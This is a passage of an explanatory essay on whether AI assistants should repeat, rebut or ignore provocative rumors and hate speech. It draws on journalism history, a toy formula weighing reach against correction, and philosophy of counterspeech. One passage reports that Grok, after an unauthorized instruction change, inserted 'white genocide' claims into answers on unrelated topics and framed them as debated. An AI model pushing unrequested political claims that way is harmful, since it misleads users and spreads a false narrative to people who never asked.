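# When AI systems should repeat, rebut or ignore provocative content

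## The choice to repeat, rebut or ignore, and how to count its effects

Editors have long had to decide what to do with material meant to provoke a reaction. A newspaper that receives a manifesto can print it, publish a rebuttal, report that it exists, or ignore it. AI systems now make similar decisions. Chat assistants answer questions about rumors, summarizers condense angry threads, and moderation systems decide which posts stay on a platform. How these systems handle provocative material may expose more people to it, and may also weaken its influence on people who have already seen it.

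Provocative content is material intended or likely to inflame people, including hate speech, extremist propaganda and false claims about charged subjects. Amplification occurs when someone's response to a message increases the number of people who encounter it or the attention it gets, so a furious denunciation can amplify a message just as an approving share can. Rebuttal means calling a claim false or wrong and giving reasons. For factual claims, researchers also use the terms "correction" and "debunking". Counterspeech is a reply that opposes hateful or harmful speech without removing it. It need not dispute any fact, so a public message welcoming the people insulted would count.

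Strategic silence and newsworthiness are ideas from journalism that support opposite choices. Strategic silence is a deliberate choice not to publish or repeat something because publishing it would harm the public. In *Stop the Presses?*, Donovan and boyd describe it as editorial discretion for the public good, and news coverage of suicide is one of their cases. Newsworthiness is the public's interest in knowing that something was said or done, and editors and platforms invoke it to publish or keep material they would otherwise leave out or remove. By selecting a story and giving it time, an outlet also indirectly tells its audience that the story is important, as eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *News value and the strategic communication professional* points out. A report on a rumor can therefore make the rumor seem more important even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

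### A rumor in an invented town

Suppose a fringe group of a few dozen people posts that immigrants in the town of Dunmere are stealing vegetables from the community gardens. The claim is false, since the gardeners have had no thefts, and the wording is insulting. Within a day, the post prompts four requests.

A resident who has seen the post privately asks a chat assistant whether the story is true. Another user wants a summary of a thread of two hundred comments about it. A third person tags the platform's chatbot in a reply to the post, so both the question and the answer are public. One of the gardeners quotes the group's sentence in full in a new post and calls it a lie, and a moderation system must judge whether the gardener has broken the platform's rule against insulting immigrants.

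The public question is the least familiar of these, but it is common on the social platform X, where users tag Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. According to PolitiFact, a user writes something like "is this accurate?" and Grok often responds in under 450 characters. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that matched their search terms. Of the posts that Grok ruled true or false, it ruled 51.4% true, which left nothing to rebut if those verdicts were right. The Dunmere claim is false by stipulation, but a real assistant has to find out whether a claim is false before rebutting it.

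### Reach, belief and reward

People who argue about amplification often treat three effects as one. More people may hear the message, more people may believe it, and the people who wrote it may get the attention they wanted, even if they convince nobody.

One of these effects can change without the others, and two can even change in opposite directions. If the Dunmere newspaper puts a correction on its front page, many subscribers will learn of the vegetable story for the first time. The number of believers may still fall, because readers who heard the story from neighbors now learn that there were no thefts. If the mayor instead writes an angry reply under the group's post, it may reach nobody new and change nobody's opinion, but the group will have a mayor's reply to show potential recruits.

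In 2025 President Donald Trump briefly shared, then deleted, an AI-generated video about "medbeds", imaginary devices that a long-standing conspiracy theory credits with curing all diseases. Yilma and Luther (2025), in *From Margins to Mainstream*, write that most of the coverage and online discussion criticized the claim or gave background on it, but still exposed new audiences to it. This exposure does not show how many of those people came to believe in medbeds. Yilma and Luther also raise a harm that a count of believers would miss: someone can reject the literal claim and still become more inclined to think that powerful institutions hide cures.

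Much of the worry about repetition rests on a link between reach and belief. People tend to judge a statement truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A rebuttal normally has to mention the claim, so it could in principle make the claim more familiar and hence more credible, though whether it does so in practice is an empirical question. Reward is harder to study because it depends on what provocateurs wanted and what they do next. Some want converts, but others want advertising money or simply enjoy causing a row, and they may welcome a well-argued rebuttal as much as praise.

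### Counting the effects of a rebuttal

A small formula helps to keep these effects apart. It is an illustration, not an established model, and all the numbers below are invented. It compares a rebuttal with saying nothing, so a result of zero means that the two come out equal:

net effect = E·c − N·h − A

E is the number of people who see the response and had already encountered the claim. N is the number who first learn of the claim from the response. The average benefit of the correction to someone who already knew the claim is c, and the average harm of first hearing the claim inside a correction is h. A is the harm of rewarding the provocateur.

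The terms need a common unit, and the simplest is one believer gained or lost. Then c = 0.10 means that one in ten already exposed people who see the rebuttal gives up the belief. An h of 0.01 means that one in a hundred newly reached people comes to believe the claim despite the rebuttal. The term A would be the number of believers the group gains later because the attention encouraged it to continue.

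Suppose a national broadcaster with 1,000,000 viewers considers a segment debunking the Dunmere story, with c = 0.10, h = 0.01 and, for the moment, A = 0. The result then depends on how many of the viewers had already heard the story.

| Viewers who had heard the claim | E | N | Benefit (E·c) | Harm (N·h) | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 950,000 | 5,000 | 9,500 | −4,500 |
| about 9% | 90,909 | 909,091 | 9,091 | 9,091 | 0 |
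| 20% | 200,000 | 800,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 | +12,000 |

The same segment does harm in the first row and good in the last. To find the break-even point, let s be the share of viewers who had heard the claim. Benefit and harm are equal when s·c = (1 − s)·h, which gives s = h/(h + c), or 0.01/0.11, about 9%. This threshold depends on the ratio of h to c, not on the size of the audience. If h were 0.001, the broadcaster could go ahead once about 1% of viewers had heard the story, while an h of 0.05 would raise the threshold to a third.

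Counting the harm from rewarding the group, A, raises the break-even share further, to (h + A/V)/(h + c), where V is the total number of viewers. If the broadcast encouraged the group to invent another rumor that won 11,000 believers, the break-even share would rise from about 9% to about 19%.

Much of the dispute over silence is about h. If h is zero, the middle term vanishes, and the segment in the first row gains 5,000 instead of losing 4,500. And h could be negative, if people who first meet a rumor together with its refutation are better protected when they later meet the rumor alone. With h = −0.01, the first row would come to +14,500. If h is zero or negative, and corrections do some good to those who had heard the claim, only A, the reward to the provocateur, can count against rebuttal. Someone who accepts that h is close to zero and still recommends silence must therefore be relying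 on A or on some harm that is not in the formula.

Published advice follows similar logic without the arithmetic. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020) recommends debunking a myth often once it has traction, but not while it is largely unknown. For example, it sees no reason to publicly correct the notion that earwax dissolves concrete if no one has heard it. Yet it also says that meeting a myth for the first time in a correction "does little damage", which means that h is small. It recommends restraint for other reasons. Debunkers have limited time, corrections can give fringe opinion undue exposure, and anyone who corrects a myth has to argue on terms someone else chose, so even a perfect rebuttal in Dunmere gets the town discussing whether immigrants steal.

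The values of c and h also depend on how the response is written. PHCC's *A Quick Guide to Public Health Misinformation* (2025), written for health communicators, recommends a "truth sandwich": open with a fact, warn that a false claim is coming, explain the claim and any tactics that helped it spread, and close with a fact. A Dunmere version would first say that nothing has gone missing from the gardens, and only then mention the rumor. The aim is to raise c and lower h, though the formula does not measure how well any particular wording does this.

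Another gap in the formula is that it counts each person once, although people talk to each other. A viewer who hears the rebuttal may pass on the rumor, the rebuttal or a garbled mixture of the two. *Debunking Rumors in Networks* (2020) gives a fuller model, in which stronger incentives to verify what one hears always raise the ratio of truth to rumor, while only injecting true messages into the network should fail in the long run. The formula also assumes that the people in N would not hear the rumor if the broadcaster stayed silent. If the Dunmere rumor is going to spread anyway, many of them would soon have heard it without any correction, and the broadcaster adds less harm than N·h.

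### Who has already heard the claim

An AI system's position depends above all on N, and N differs greatly among the requests from Dunmere.

The resident who privately asks whether immigrants are stealing vegetables has already heard the claim, so E is 1 and N is 0. The group cannot see the conversation, so A is also close to zero, leaving only c. Any rebuttal that helps at all is therefore better than none, and declining to discuss the claim protects nobody from hearing it. If a million people each asked privately, the formula would give a benefit of 100,000 with no harm to subtract, whereas a single broadcast to a million people could have a negative net effect. This is the main reason rules written for newspapers do not transfer directly to chat assistants.

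N is near zero here but not always exactly zero, because a user who asks what people are saying about Dunmere may never have heard of the vegetables until the assistant repeats the rumor. Users who ask a question are also not always open to the answer. Wack and Warren had a language model classify the public requests they collected, and it marked 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users tag the chatbot only to mock the person who posted. N is still zero for these users, but c may be zero too.

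When an assistant is asked for a summary, it also matters how the text reached it. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave, allows an assistant to translate, summarize or classify text that the user has supplied, even if the assistant would not be allowed to write such text itself. The stated reason is that transforming content the user already has adds minimal risk, which is the N-near-zero argument again. The assistant may not, however, follow a link or a title to retrieve disallowed content. This limit makes sense in terms of exposure, since someone who sends a link to the Dunmere thread instead of pasting it in may not have read any of it. OpenAI has since replaced this version. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five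 values, and the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the result similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice.

A public reply falls between a private answer and a broadcast. The person who tagged the chatbot has seen the post, and so, probably, have most readers who scroll far enough to find the answer. But anyone can read the reply, and it adds to the activity around the post, which may lead a platform's ranking system to show the post more widely. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies within existing threads, where the material was already visible. The median answer drew only 44 views. With the invented values above and no reward to the group, if 4 of those 44 readers had already seen the material, they would be enough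 to offset the 40 who had not.

The balance is different when an assistant raises a claim that nobody asked about. In May 2025, Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked Grok to confirm a baseball player's salary and received an account of the genocide claim, which Grok called "highly debated". xAI said an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone who asks about baseball has given no sign of having heard the claim, so the assistant is much closer to a newspaper choosing its front page than to a librarian answering a question, and the arguments for editorial restraint apply almost fully. Because Grok presented the claim as an open debate, even readers who already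 knew of it got little that could count as a correction.

The moderation system decides whether somebody else's response reaches an audience. If it removes the gardener's post, it spares new readers the insult but also takes the rebuttal away from neighbors who had heard the rumor and might have stopped believing it. If one of the group's supporters had posted the quoted sentence with approval, removal would only reduce the claim's reach, because there would be no rebuttal to lose. A system that looks only for the quoted words will treat both posts alike.

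## The case for silence and what news coverage does

The argument for leaving provocative material alone comes mostly from newspapers, because extremist groups have courted them for a century. In 1921 the New York World ran a three-week investigation of the Ku Klux Klan. Thousands of readers then joined the Klan, according to the historian Felix Harcourt, cited in a Guardian op-ed by Donovan and boyd that is excerpted in Hot Air's *The case for quarantining extremist ideas* (2018). The World had printed a picture of a membership application, which readers tore out and used to sign up, according to Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am*. Few historical cases show so directly that investigating a group can bring it recruits. But much of the damage may have come from that one picture, which the World could have left out of the series.

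Black newspapers of the 1920s called their approach to the Klan "dignified silence", although they printed some Klan news, such as canceled parades, rejected donations and resignations. Their readers learned that the Klan existed and was having trouble, which gave a potential recruit little to admire.

### Quarantining the American Nazis

After the Second World War, American Jewish organizations adopted a similar policy, called quarantine. One of its main targets was George Lincoln Rockwell, who founded the American Nazi Party in 1959. Powell (1997), in *When Hate Came to Town*, estimates that the party had fewer than 3,000 members at its height, and only about 30 committed followers. Rockwell made up for the small numbers with stunts, such as nailing a huge swastika to his house and sending uniformed men to picket theaters showing *Exodus*, a film about the founding of Israel. He aimed to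 aggravate Jewish groups until "they will have to notice us". The riots that followed in Chicago, Boston and Philadelphia got him headlines.

Quarantine meant withholding the reaction, which took a good deal of work behind the scenes. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Committee Program for Combating Bigots Stresses Quarantine* describes a pamphlet on the method by S. Andhil Fineberg of the American Jewish Committee. Fineberg advised communities not to debate bigots, sue them for libel or put pressure on the media. They should supply facts to friendly inquirers and privately warn local opinion leaders before a bigot came to town. When Rockwell spoke at Wake Forest University in North Carolina in 1967, the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organization, had already briefed the college and the media on his need for publicity. According to an account posted by UNC Libraries, the audience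 neither cheered nor jeered, and Rockwell stared at it expectantly when he had finished.

Donovan and boyd say that the party recruited more members where local newspapers covered it than where Jewish groups had persuaded them not to. Supporters of quarantine would expect this, but nobody assigned coverage to towns at random. Places with well-connected Jewish groups may have been poor recruiting grounds anyway, and newspapers may have written most about the party where it was already growing.

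### Why a denial can suit a manipulator

Donovan and boyd build on this history in "Stop the Presses?", which uses white violence and suicide as two cases where careless coverage harms the public. They start from the fact that editors always choose what to publish, and what they leave out can matter as much as what they print. An editor who covers a Klan rally therefore shares responsibility for the effects of that choice. They extend this responsibility to the companies whose algorithms rank and recommend news, and they call the practice they want from both editors and companies "strategic amplification".

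The name "strategic silence" was changed partly out of tact. In *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) told a conference of journalists that they kept hearing the term as an order to keep quiet. She answered the charge of censorship by pointing out that the conference had a limited number of speaking slots. Leaving people off the program does not stop them from speaking elsewhere.

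The same talk explains why manipulators may welcome a denial. According to boyd, they first create a spectacle on social media to attract reporters. They attach an unfamiliar phrase to it, so that people who hear the phrase on the news will search for it and find material the manipulators have prepared. This works best in a data void, where a search turns up little reliable information. When a platform bans them, they pose as "digital martyrs" and use the ban to radicalize sympathizers.

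Her main example is the phrase "crisis actor". After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, conspiracy theorists used it to allege that witnesses who appeared on television were performers. Over the next six years, networks of online antagonists pushed the phrase after each mass tragedy and used fake accounts to ask journalists whether the claim was true. Even an on-air denial introduced the phrase to a national audience, and viewers who distrusted the news would probably look it up. According to boyd, searches spiked once news outlets began denying the claim.

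A spike in searches shows that coverage prompts people to search, but it does not show what they believe afterward. In the formula for the Dunmere rumor, it is evidence about N, the number of people newly reached, but not about h, the harm done to each. A few days after the talk, the journalist Casey Newton raised a related doubt in The Verge. *How a new class of “digital martyrs” are manipulating social networks* pointed to recent evidence that the "boomerang" effect, in which people respond to a challenge by believing the opposite, is overstated. Newton also thought boyd had paid too little attention to the platforms. The conspiracy theorist Alex Jones became hard for the press to ignore only after Facebook, YouTube and Twitter had given him an audience of millions.

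### Waiting for the tipping point

Most advocates of silence want news outlets to wait until a claim has spread beyond the community where it began, and then cover it without repeating its slogans, names or links. Claire Wardle, a co-founder of First Draft, an organization that trained journalists to handle misinformation, helped popularize the idea of a "tipping point" for such decisions. Reporting before that point gives a rumor publicity it would otherwise lack, but if reporters wait too long, people may already believe it.

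The media scholar Whitney Phillips also proposes the tipping point as one of her tests in *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018). Phillips interviewed 50 people with close knowledge of the news media, mainly about how journalists had covered internet trolls, conspiracy theories and white nationalists around the 2016 US election. Most of the reporters were deeply worried about publicizing such material, and just as many worried about leaving it out. They feared that if they stayed silent, a less informed colleague might cover the story badly, or the ideology might grow unopposed.

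Phillips asks editors to consider whether a story would do some social good, such as opening a new conversation, and whether it could cause harm, for example by retraumatizing victims or giving imitators a model. For false claims, one interviewee suggested also asking whether readers would learn something useful, such as how to recognize a manipulator's methods, and whether dislodging a falsehood in some places is worth the risk of entrenching it in others. If the answer to every question is no, the story should wait.

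The tipping point is in effect a rule of thumb for the break-even share. An editor waits until enough of the audience has heard the claim that correcting it would do more good than introducing it to everyone else would do harm. But editors can rarely observe how much of their audience has heard a claim, and a phrase that fills a reporter's social media feed may be unknown to the paper's readers. News outlets can also push a claim past the tipping point. Phillips describes an expectation that journalists report on whatever other journalists are covering, so one careless early story can give other outlets a reason to cover the claim.

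Once a story qualifies for coverage, journalists must decide how much detail to include. A mass shooting passes the tipping point immediately, Phillips told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Journalists have to walk a fine line, says disinformation expert Whitney Phillips* (2019), but reporters need not print everything they know about the killer. After a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto in 2018 and killed 10 people, much of the coverage mentioned his link to an online subculture of misogynistic men who call themselves "incels". Google searches for the subculture rose 20-fold in a day, according to Nieman Reports. In boyd's view, the attack was unquestionably newsworthy, but journalists could have described the misogyny without supplying the word, which she compared to a phone number for joining the Klan. Newton was less sure that a press-wide decision never to print "incel" would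 do any good. It would certainly leave parents who heard the word from a teenager with no news report explaining it.

In Dunmere, the local newspaper would first find out whether anyone beyond the fringe group was repeating the story about stolen vegetables. If so, it would report that no one had stolen from the gardeners and interview some of the immigrants, but leave out the group's name and its exact words. Phillips told Nieman Reports that the perspective of the people targeted is missing from almost every account of racist or misogynistic messages.

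### Suicide, shootings and terrorism

The best evidence that coverage can do harm comes from research on suicide. In a 2020 BMJ meta-analysis, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled 20 studies of media reports and suicide rates. Suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after media reports of a celebrity's death by suicide. Where the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. For general reporting on suicide, each additional article was associated with a 0.2% increase in suicides, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

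These studies are observational, and a famous person's death might distress admirers however the press handled it. But grief alone would not easily explain the larger rise in deaths by the method that the reports had described. Some coverage also seems to protect people, and an editor who banned the whole subject would lose it. In a 2010 study of nearly 500 Austrian newspaper reports, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides tended to fall after stories about people who had considered suicide and coped with the crisis in other ways. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself.

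Researchers disagree more about mass killings. Some killers plainly study their predecessors and want to be famous, but it is hard to tell whether coverage changes the number of attacks, because the deadliest attacks also get the most coverage. In 2015 Sherry Towers and colleagues fitted a contagion model to US data and estimated that each mass killing with firearms led to about 0.3 more, with the risk raised for about 13 days. Their model used the timing of attacks and did not measure coverage directly. In 2018 Adam Lankford and Sara Tomek looked for the same short-term contagion and did not find it, although Lankford's research does not rule out imitation over longer periods.

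The economist Michael Jetter used natural disasters to try to determine whether news coverage of terrorism leads to more attacks. A large disaster pushes other stories out of the news for reasons unrelated to terrorism, so if attacks then become rarer, the reduced coverage is a plausible explanation. Jetter applied this reasoning to New York Times coverage and attacks in 201 countries from 1970 to 2012. He estimated that one additional article about an attack increased the number of later attacks in the same country by 11 to 15%.

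Jetter and Jay Walker then compared ABC's evening news with US mass shootings from 2013 to 2016, and concluded that coverage accounted for more than half of the shootings. That is a surprisingly large share for an effect that Lankford and Tomek could not detect. The method also assumes that disasters influence shootings only by displacing news about shootings, but a week of disaster footage might affect a potential attacker in other ways.

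The concern about reward probably applies to insults and false rumors too. A group that posts a slur to get attention and receives a week of headlines has a reason to post another, and slurs take little effort to produce. The journalists Phillips interviewed advised treating coordinated harassment as contagious, like suicide and terrorism. The lesson about detail also seems to apply. The method in a suicide report and the slogan in a story about extremists both give a susceptible reader something to act on, and a reporter can usually leave them out and still report the story.

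The 13% and 30% increases in deaths cannot be used to estimate h, the share of new readers who would believe a rumor they first read in a correction. Researchers on suicide and shootings count deaths, whereas the Dunmere newspaper would be worried about what its readers came to believe. The newspaper can also refute the vegetable story in the same sentence that mentions it, which no reporter can do with a suicide. The research on violence mainly supports giving a positive value to A, the harm done by rewarding the provocateur.

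### When others keep talking

One editor's silence achieves little if competitors run the story. In 2010 Terry Jones, the pastor of a tiny church in Florida, threatened to burn the Quran. By boyd's account, most major outlets ignored him at first, but he used coverage from bloggers and smaller outlets to pressure them until the national media followed. Jones called off the burning, then went ahead in March 2011 after coverage had faded, and at least 12 people died when violent protests broke out in Afghanistan. For boyd, the case shows that the choices of major outlets still matter, because they carry a story to a much wider audience than bloggers can. It equally supports Newton's main objection, that strategic silence requires a level of cooperation that the national media has rarely shown and that some, Newton added, would call collusion.

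News organizations do sometimes cooperate. The New York Times led a media blackout on the Taliban's kidnapping of its correspondent David Rohde until he escaped. After the 2019 attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, some of New Zealand's major news organizations promised to limit coverage of statements championing white supremacist or terrorist ideology. Nieman Reports described a study of 6,337 stories about the attacks, which found that only 14% of US publications named the killer. Truthout's *Those Nazi Rallies Are Not for the Left. They’re for Centrist Journalists* describes a white supremacist rally that most local outlets ignored. One station, KARK, announced that it did not plan to cover the rally and encouraged other outlets to do the same. Editors had only one event or one person to consider in each of these cases, whereas a rumor that circulates for years gives them many more occasions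 to stop cooperating.

Phillips herself later had second thoughts. In *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification* (2024), she notes that millions of people now get their information from platforms such as TikTok, so journalists control less of the attention a message receives. She also thinks that some outlets learned the lesson about amplification "a little too well". They stopped faithfully reporting Donald Trump's most outrageous false statements, which kept circulating in right-wing networks, and many people outside those networks became less aware of what he was saying. When outlets stay silent in this way, the message still reaches its original audience, but other people aren't warned about it.

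Trying to suppress something can also advertise it. This is known as the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, who sued in 2003 over an aerial photograph that showed her house in Malibu. Before the lawsuit, the picture had been downloaded six times. In the following month, more than 400,000 people visited the website that carried it. In 2018, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied a much larger case, China's sudden blocking of Instagram in 2014. Many users obtained software to get around the block, and the same software let them reach Facebook, Twitter and other sites that the government had censored for years. Both were visible attempts to take something away. A newspaper that never mentions a rumor gives its readers nothing to notice, so the Streisand effect is a stronger argument against bans and removals than against an editor's decision to leave a story out.

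Digital martyrs exploit the effect on purpose. Twitter banned one provocateur in 2016, and boyd argues that the resulting coverage made him famous and more influential. Bans do not usually seem to help the people banned this much. In 2021 Shagun Jhaver and colleagues compared activity on Twitter before and after it banned three provocateurs, including Alex Jones. Conversation about all three fell, and their supporters became less active and less toxic. But the researchers looked only at Twitter, so some of the activity may have moved elsewhere.

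### What silence asks of the people attacked

Quarantine also required restraint from the people the Nazis were threatening. In May 1961 Rockwell announced that he would take a "hate bus" to New Orleans and picket both the opening of *Exodus* and the local branch of the NAACP, the Black civil rights organization. Leaders of the Anti-Defamation League quickly contacted the city's television and radio stations and daily newspapers to prevent publicity, which is hard to reconcile with Fineberg's advice against pressuring the media. According to Powell, the policy suited their wish to avoid controversy and keep the word "Jew" off the front page. The League's leaders never considered allying with Rockwell's Black targets.

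About 50 families of Holocaust survivors lived in the city, and many refused to cooperate. They had lost relatives to people in the same uniform, and they felt an obligation to bear witness. On the night of the opening, 20 survivors went to the theater with baseball bats and iron pipes. Police arrested Rockwell and his men as the survivors approached. The courts later threw out the convictions, which Rockwell celebrated as a total victory. The survivors had come close to giving him the riot he wanted. Yet Powell found that they remembered the night with deep satisfaction because they had faced down the Nazis and made the rest of the city take them seriously, a benefit that a count of Rockwell's new recruits would not measure.

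Opinion later moved toward the survivors. In 1977 Frank Collin, another Nazi leader, planned a march through Skokie, an Illinois suburb where about 7,000 survivors lived. *Jews, Nazis, and Civil Liberties* (Dalin, 1980) describes a growing consensus among American Jews that ignoring such groups was "inappropriate and outdated". Jewish organizations prepared a counter-demonstration for 50,000 people, and Collin canceled the march a few days beforehand. He said he had wanted a different location all along, but few people believed him. The threat of the counter-demonstration may have kept the Nazis from marching in Skokie, but by then the plan had led to more than a year of legal battles and brought Collin the media attention he had hoped for from the start.

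Journalists have had a similar argument. In CJR's *Should we cover right-wing extremism?* (2018), the reporter John Sepulvado compares ignoring white nationalism to pretending not to have a tumor, and calls it arrogant to think that the press could make a movement such as QAnon grow. Phillips, interviewed for the same article, replies that to people under threat, a sympathetic profile of a white nationalist can feel like handing weapons to an attacker. She recalls a reporter in North Carolina whose newsroom covered Klan rallies in the 1970s with only the basic facts and no quotations. Her proposal leaves room for the people extremists target to be heard. But it would rule out what Sepulvado wants, which is for reporters to question extremists until their arguments fail.

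### When a few companies answer the questions

The press stays silent on a subject only if hundreds of competing editors each choose to, whereas an AI company can write one rule and apply it to every conversation its assistant has. If a few companies answer a large share of the public's questions, similar rules at each of them could come close to the general silence that newspapers never achieved. This could happen without any agreement between the companies, because firms that fear the same scandals may become cautious about the same subjects.

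This silence would be easiest to impose when people ask about a rumor, but it would be least useful then, since they have already heard it. It makes more sense when the assistant chooses what to bring up, for example when it compiles a morning news summary or answers a broad question about extremism. It could then follow boyd's advice and leave out a recruiting slogan, unless the user asked about it.

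Concentration also strengthens an old objection to silence. The filmmaker Errol Morris, who could not get US distribution for a documentary about Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, asked who would have the authority to decide what people may hear. Erik Wemple, a media critic at the Washington Post, insisted that such decisions belong to newsrooms, not to sheriffs or attorneys general. A government that wanted a subject to disappear from AI answers would have to pressure only a few companies. Omissions would also be hard to detect, because readers can compare newspapers' front pages but nobody sees everyone's private conversations. When an instruction made Grok insert claims about South Africa into unrelated answers, users noticed within days because the answers were so strange. An instruction to avoid a subject would have been much harder to notice.

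The communication scholar Mike Ananny suggested a partial remedy in Nieman Lab after amateur investigators online tried and failed to identify the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers. He proposed that news organizations and social media users consider announcing when they are staying silent and why. An assistant could tell users that it has left out a group's slogan because the group uses it to recruit. Only users who then asked for the slogan would see it.

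## The case for rebuttal

The case for answering harmful speech grew out of arguments against punishing it. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a suppressed opinion may turn out to be true, or partly true. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the truth, which becomes a "dead dogma". On this view, the residents of Dunmere benefit from having to explain how they know that nobody is stealing vegetables. But Mill made an exception for speech that amounts to incitement in its setting. In *Directive and Empowering Rules for Free Speech*, the philosopher Langton (2026) cites his example of a rabble-rouser who tells a crowd that corn dealers starve the poor.

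Justice Louis Brandeis of the US Supreme Court made a similar argument in 1927 in *Whitney v. California*, the case of a woman convicted for helping to found a communist party. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the Court cited this reasoning in 2012 when it struck down a law against false claims about military honors.

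Mill and Brandeis were arguing against state coercion, so they give little reason to criticize an editor who ignores a rumor. To show that someone ought to reply, a defender of rebuttal also has to show that replies do some good. In *Counterspeech*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson (2023) point out that whether a reply does good depends on the harm it is meant to address. Figures showing no thefts in Dunmere might correct a false belief but leave immigrants as stigmatized as before, while a joke at the group's expense might reduce the stigma without informing anyone.

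### Blocking what a speaker takes for granted

Suppose a member of the group writes, "Even the immigrants left the tomatoes alone this week." The sentence takes for granted that immigrants usually steal, and a neighbor who replies only about the tomatoes leaves that assumption unchallenged. Langton recommends "blocking", or bringing the hidden assumption into the open and refusing to accept it. The neighbor could ask, "What do you mean, 'even'?" The abstract of Langton's lecture, in CEPPA's *2016 Knox Lecture* (2016), describes blocking as a way for hearers and bystanders to undo harmful speech instead of refuting it.

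The idea comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people do things with words, such as marrying or naming a ship, and that the words work only under certain conditions. If a passer-by smashes the bottle against the hull, the ship still has no name. Similarly, a group that announces "Dunmere doesn't want these people" is trying to lower the immigrants' standing in the town, which requires the authority to speak for Dunmere. If a neighbor answers, "You don't speak for us", the announcement fails, and the group has only expressed its own dislike. Langton thinks such a reply can even change what the earlier words did, much as a victim's later death turns a stabbing into a killing.

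Lepoutre (2019), in *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?*, accepts this for the sake of argument but replies that blocking leaves the causal effects unchanged. If an immigrant family reads the post at breakfast and the neighbor answers at noon, the family has still spent the morning frightened. Blocking also works only where the speaker's authority is open to challenge, so it would do less against the mayor than against a fringe group.

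An AI assistant can use part of this method. If a user asks why the council lets immigrants steal from the gardens, an answer about council policy would imply that they do, so the assistant should first say that there have been no thefts. But it cannot say "You don't speak for us", because it does not live in Dunmere. And since the conversation is private, the immigrants never learn that anyone contradicted the group.

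### Answering without repeating

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan doubts that replies can repair much of the damage. *More Speech To Remedy Harmful Speech*, McGowan's short piece in The Spoke, lists six problems. Several concern the people expected to reply, who are often the targets of the abuse. They rarely answer it in public places, and doing so can be exhausting or dangerous. Listeners may not believe them either. To someone who believes the Dunmere rumor, an immigrant who denies stealing sounds like a thief denying it. McGowan's other objections concern language itself. A racist epithet is not an argument, so a counterargument does not address what it does. The epithet also brings a stereotype to mind, and a reply cannot undo that.

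Lepoutre explains this last problem by noting that each remark changes what it is acceptable to discuss next. Once someone has said that immigrants steal vegetables, immigrants' honesty is a topic of conversation. A neighbor who replies "Immigrants do not steal vegetables" disputes the claim but keeps the topic going. Lepoutre argues that this is already an injustice when the claim is hateful, because people whose basic standing is up for debate cannot be sure that others regard them as equals. With ordinary misinformation, the danger is that a denial triggers the illusory truth effect. Cepollaro and colleagues, who include Lepoutre, later noted evidence that people often exaggerate this risk.

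Unlike the editor's worry about amplification, this worry is about how much attention a claim gets within a conversation, so it can arise even when everyone present has already heard the claim.

Lepoutre's solution is "positive counterspeech", which states a truth that rules out the falsehood without mentioning it. In the "I Have a Dream" speech, Martin Luther King Jr. described a future of racial equality instead of listing racist stereotypes and denying them. During the Brexit campaign, opponents of the claim that Britain sent the European Union £350 million a week could have publicized the real contribution as a share of government spending. In Dunmere, the newspaper could report that immigrant and local families had shared a good harvest. The method relies on the same feature of attention that troubles McGowan, since a true picture is also hard to dislodge once it is in people's minds.

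Fraser (2023), in *How to talk back*, thinks Lepoutre misdiagnoses the problem. Someone who hears that Kampala is the largest city in Uganda does not normally start to wonder whether it isn't, so affirming or denying a claim does not by itself bring the opposite to mind. In Fraser's view, the problem is the question a reply seems to answer. "Immigrants work hard in the gardens" is positive, but it answers "What are immigrants like?", and people whose standing is secure do not have to hear others debate that. Fraser would mention the favorable fact in passing, as in "The gardens, which immigrant families helped to plant, open at nine on Saturday."

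### When the user asks about the claim by name

Lepoutre concedes that some claims, such as the conspiracy theory that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, have no positive alternative. Insisting that Obama was born in Hawaii would be odd if nobody had said otherwise, so even the true statement calls the false one to mind. The same difficulty arises when the resident asks an assistant whether immigrants are stealing vegetables. An answer about the good harvest would still remind the resident of the rumor, and it would look evasive.

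For such cases, Lepoutre suggests warning people about unreliable sources before they see the claim. The resident has already seen it, but if the assistant knows the group has invented stories before, it can say so, which may help with the next rumor.

Lepoutre's solution therefore fails when a user asks about a claim by name, but there is also much less need for it, because the user has already made the claim the topic and a direct denial adds little to its prominence. The philosophers' advice still helps with wording the denial. The assistant should begin with a plain "no", because a survey of opinions on whether immigrants steal would treat a settled question as open, as Grok did with "white genocide". It can leave out insults aimed at the group. If it knows how the rumor started, it should explain that too. Lepoutre cites research in which people were more likely to give up a false report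 about the cause of a fire when they received another explanation.

If the user asks a broader question, such as what the community gardens are like, positive counterspeech works as Lepoutre intended, because the assistant can describe the gardens accurately without mentioning theft.

### What a private conversation can change

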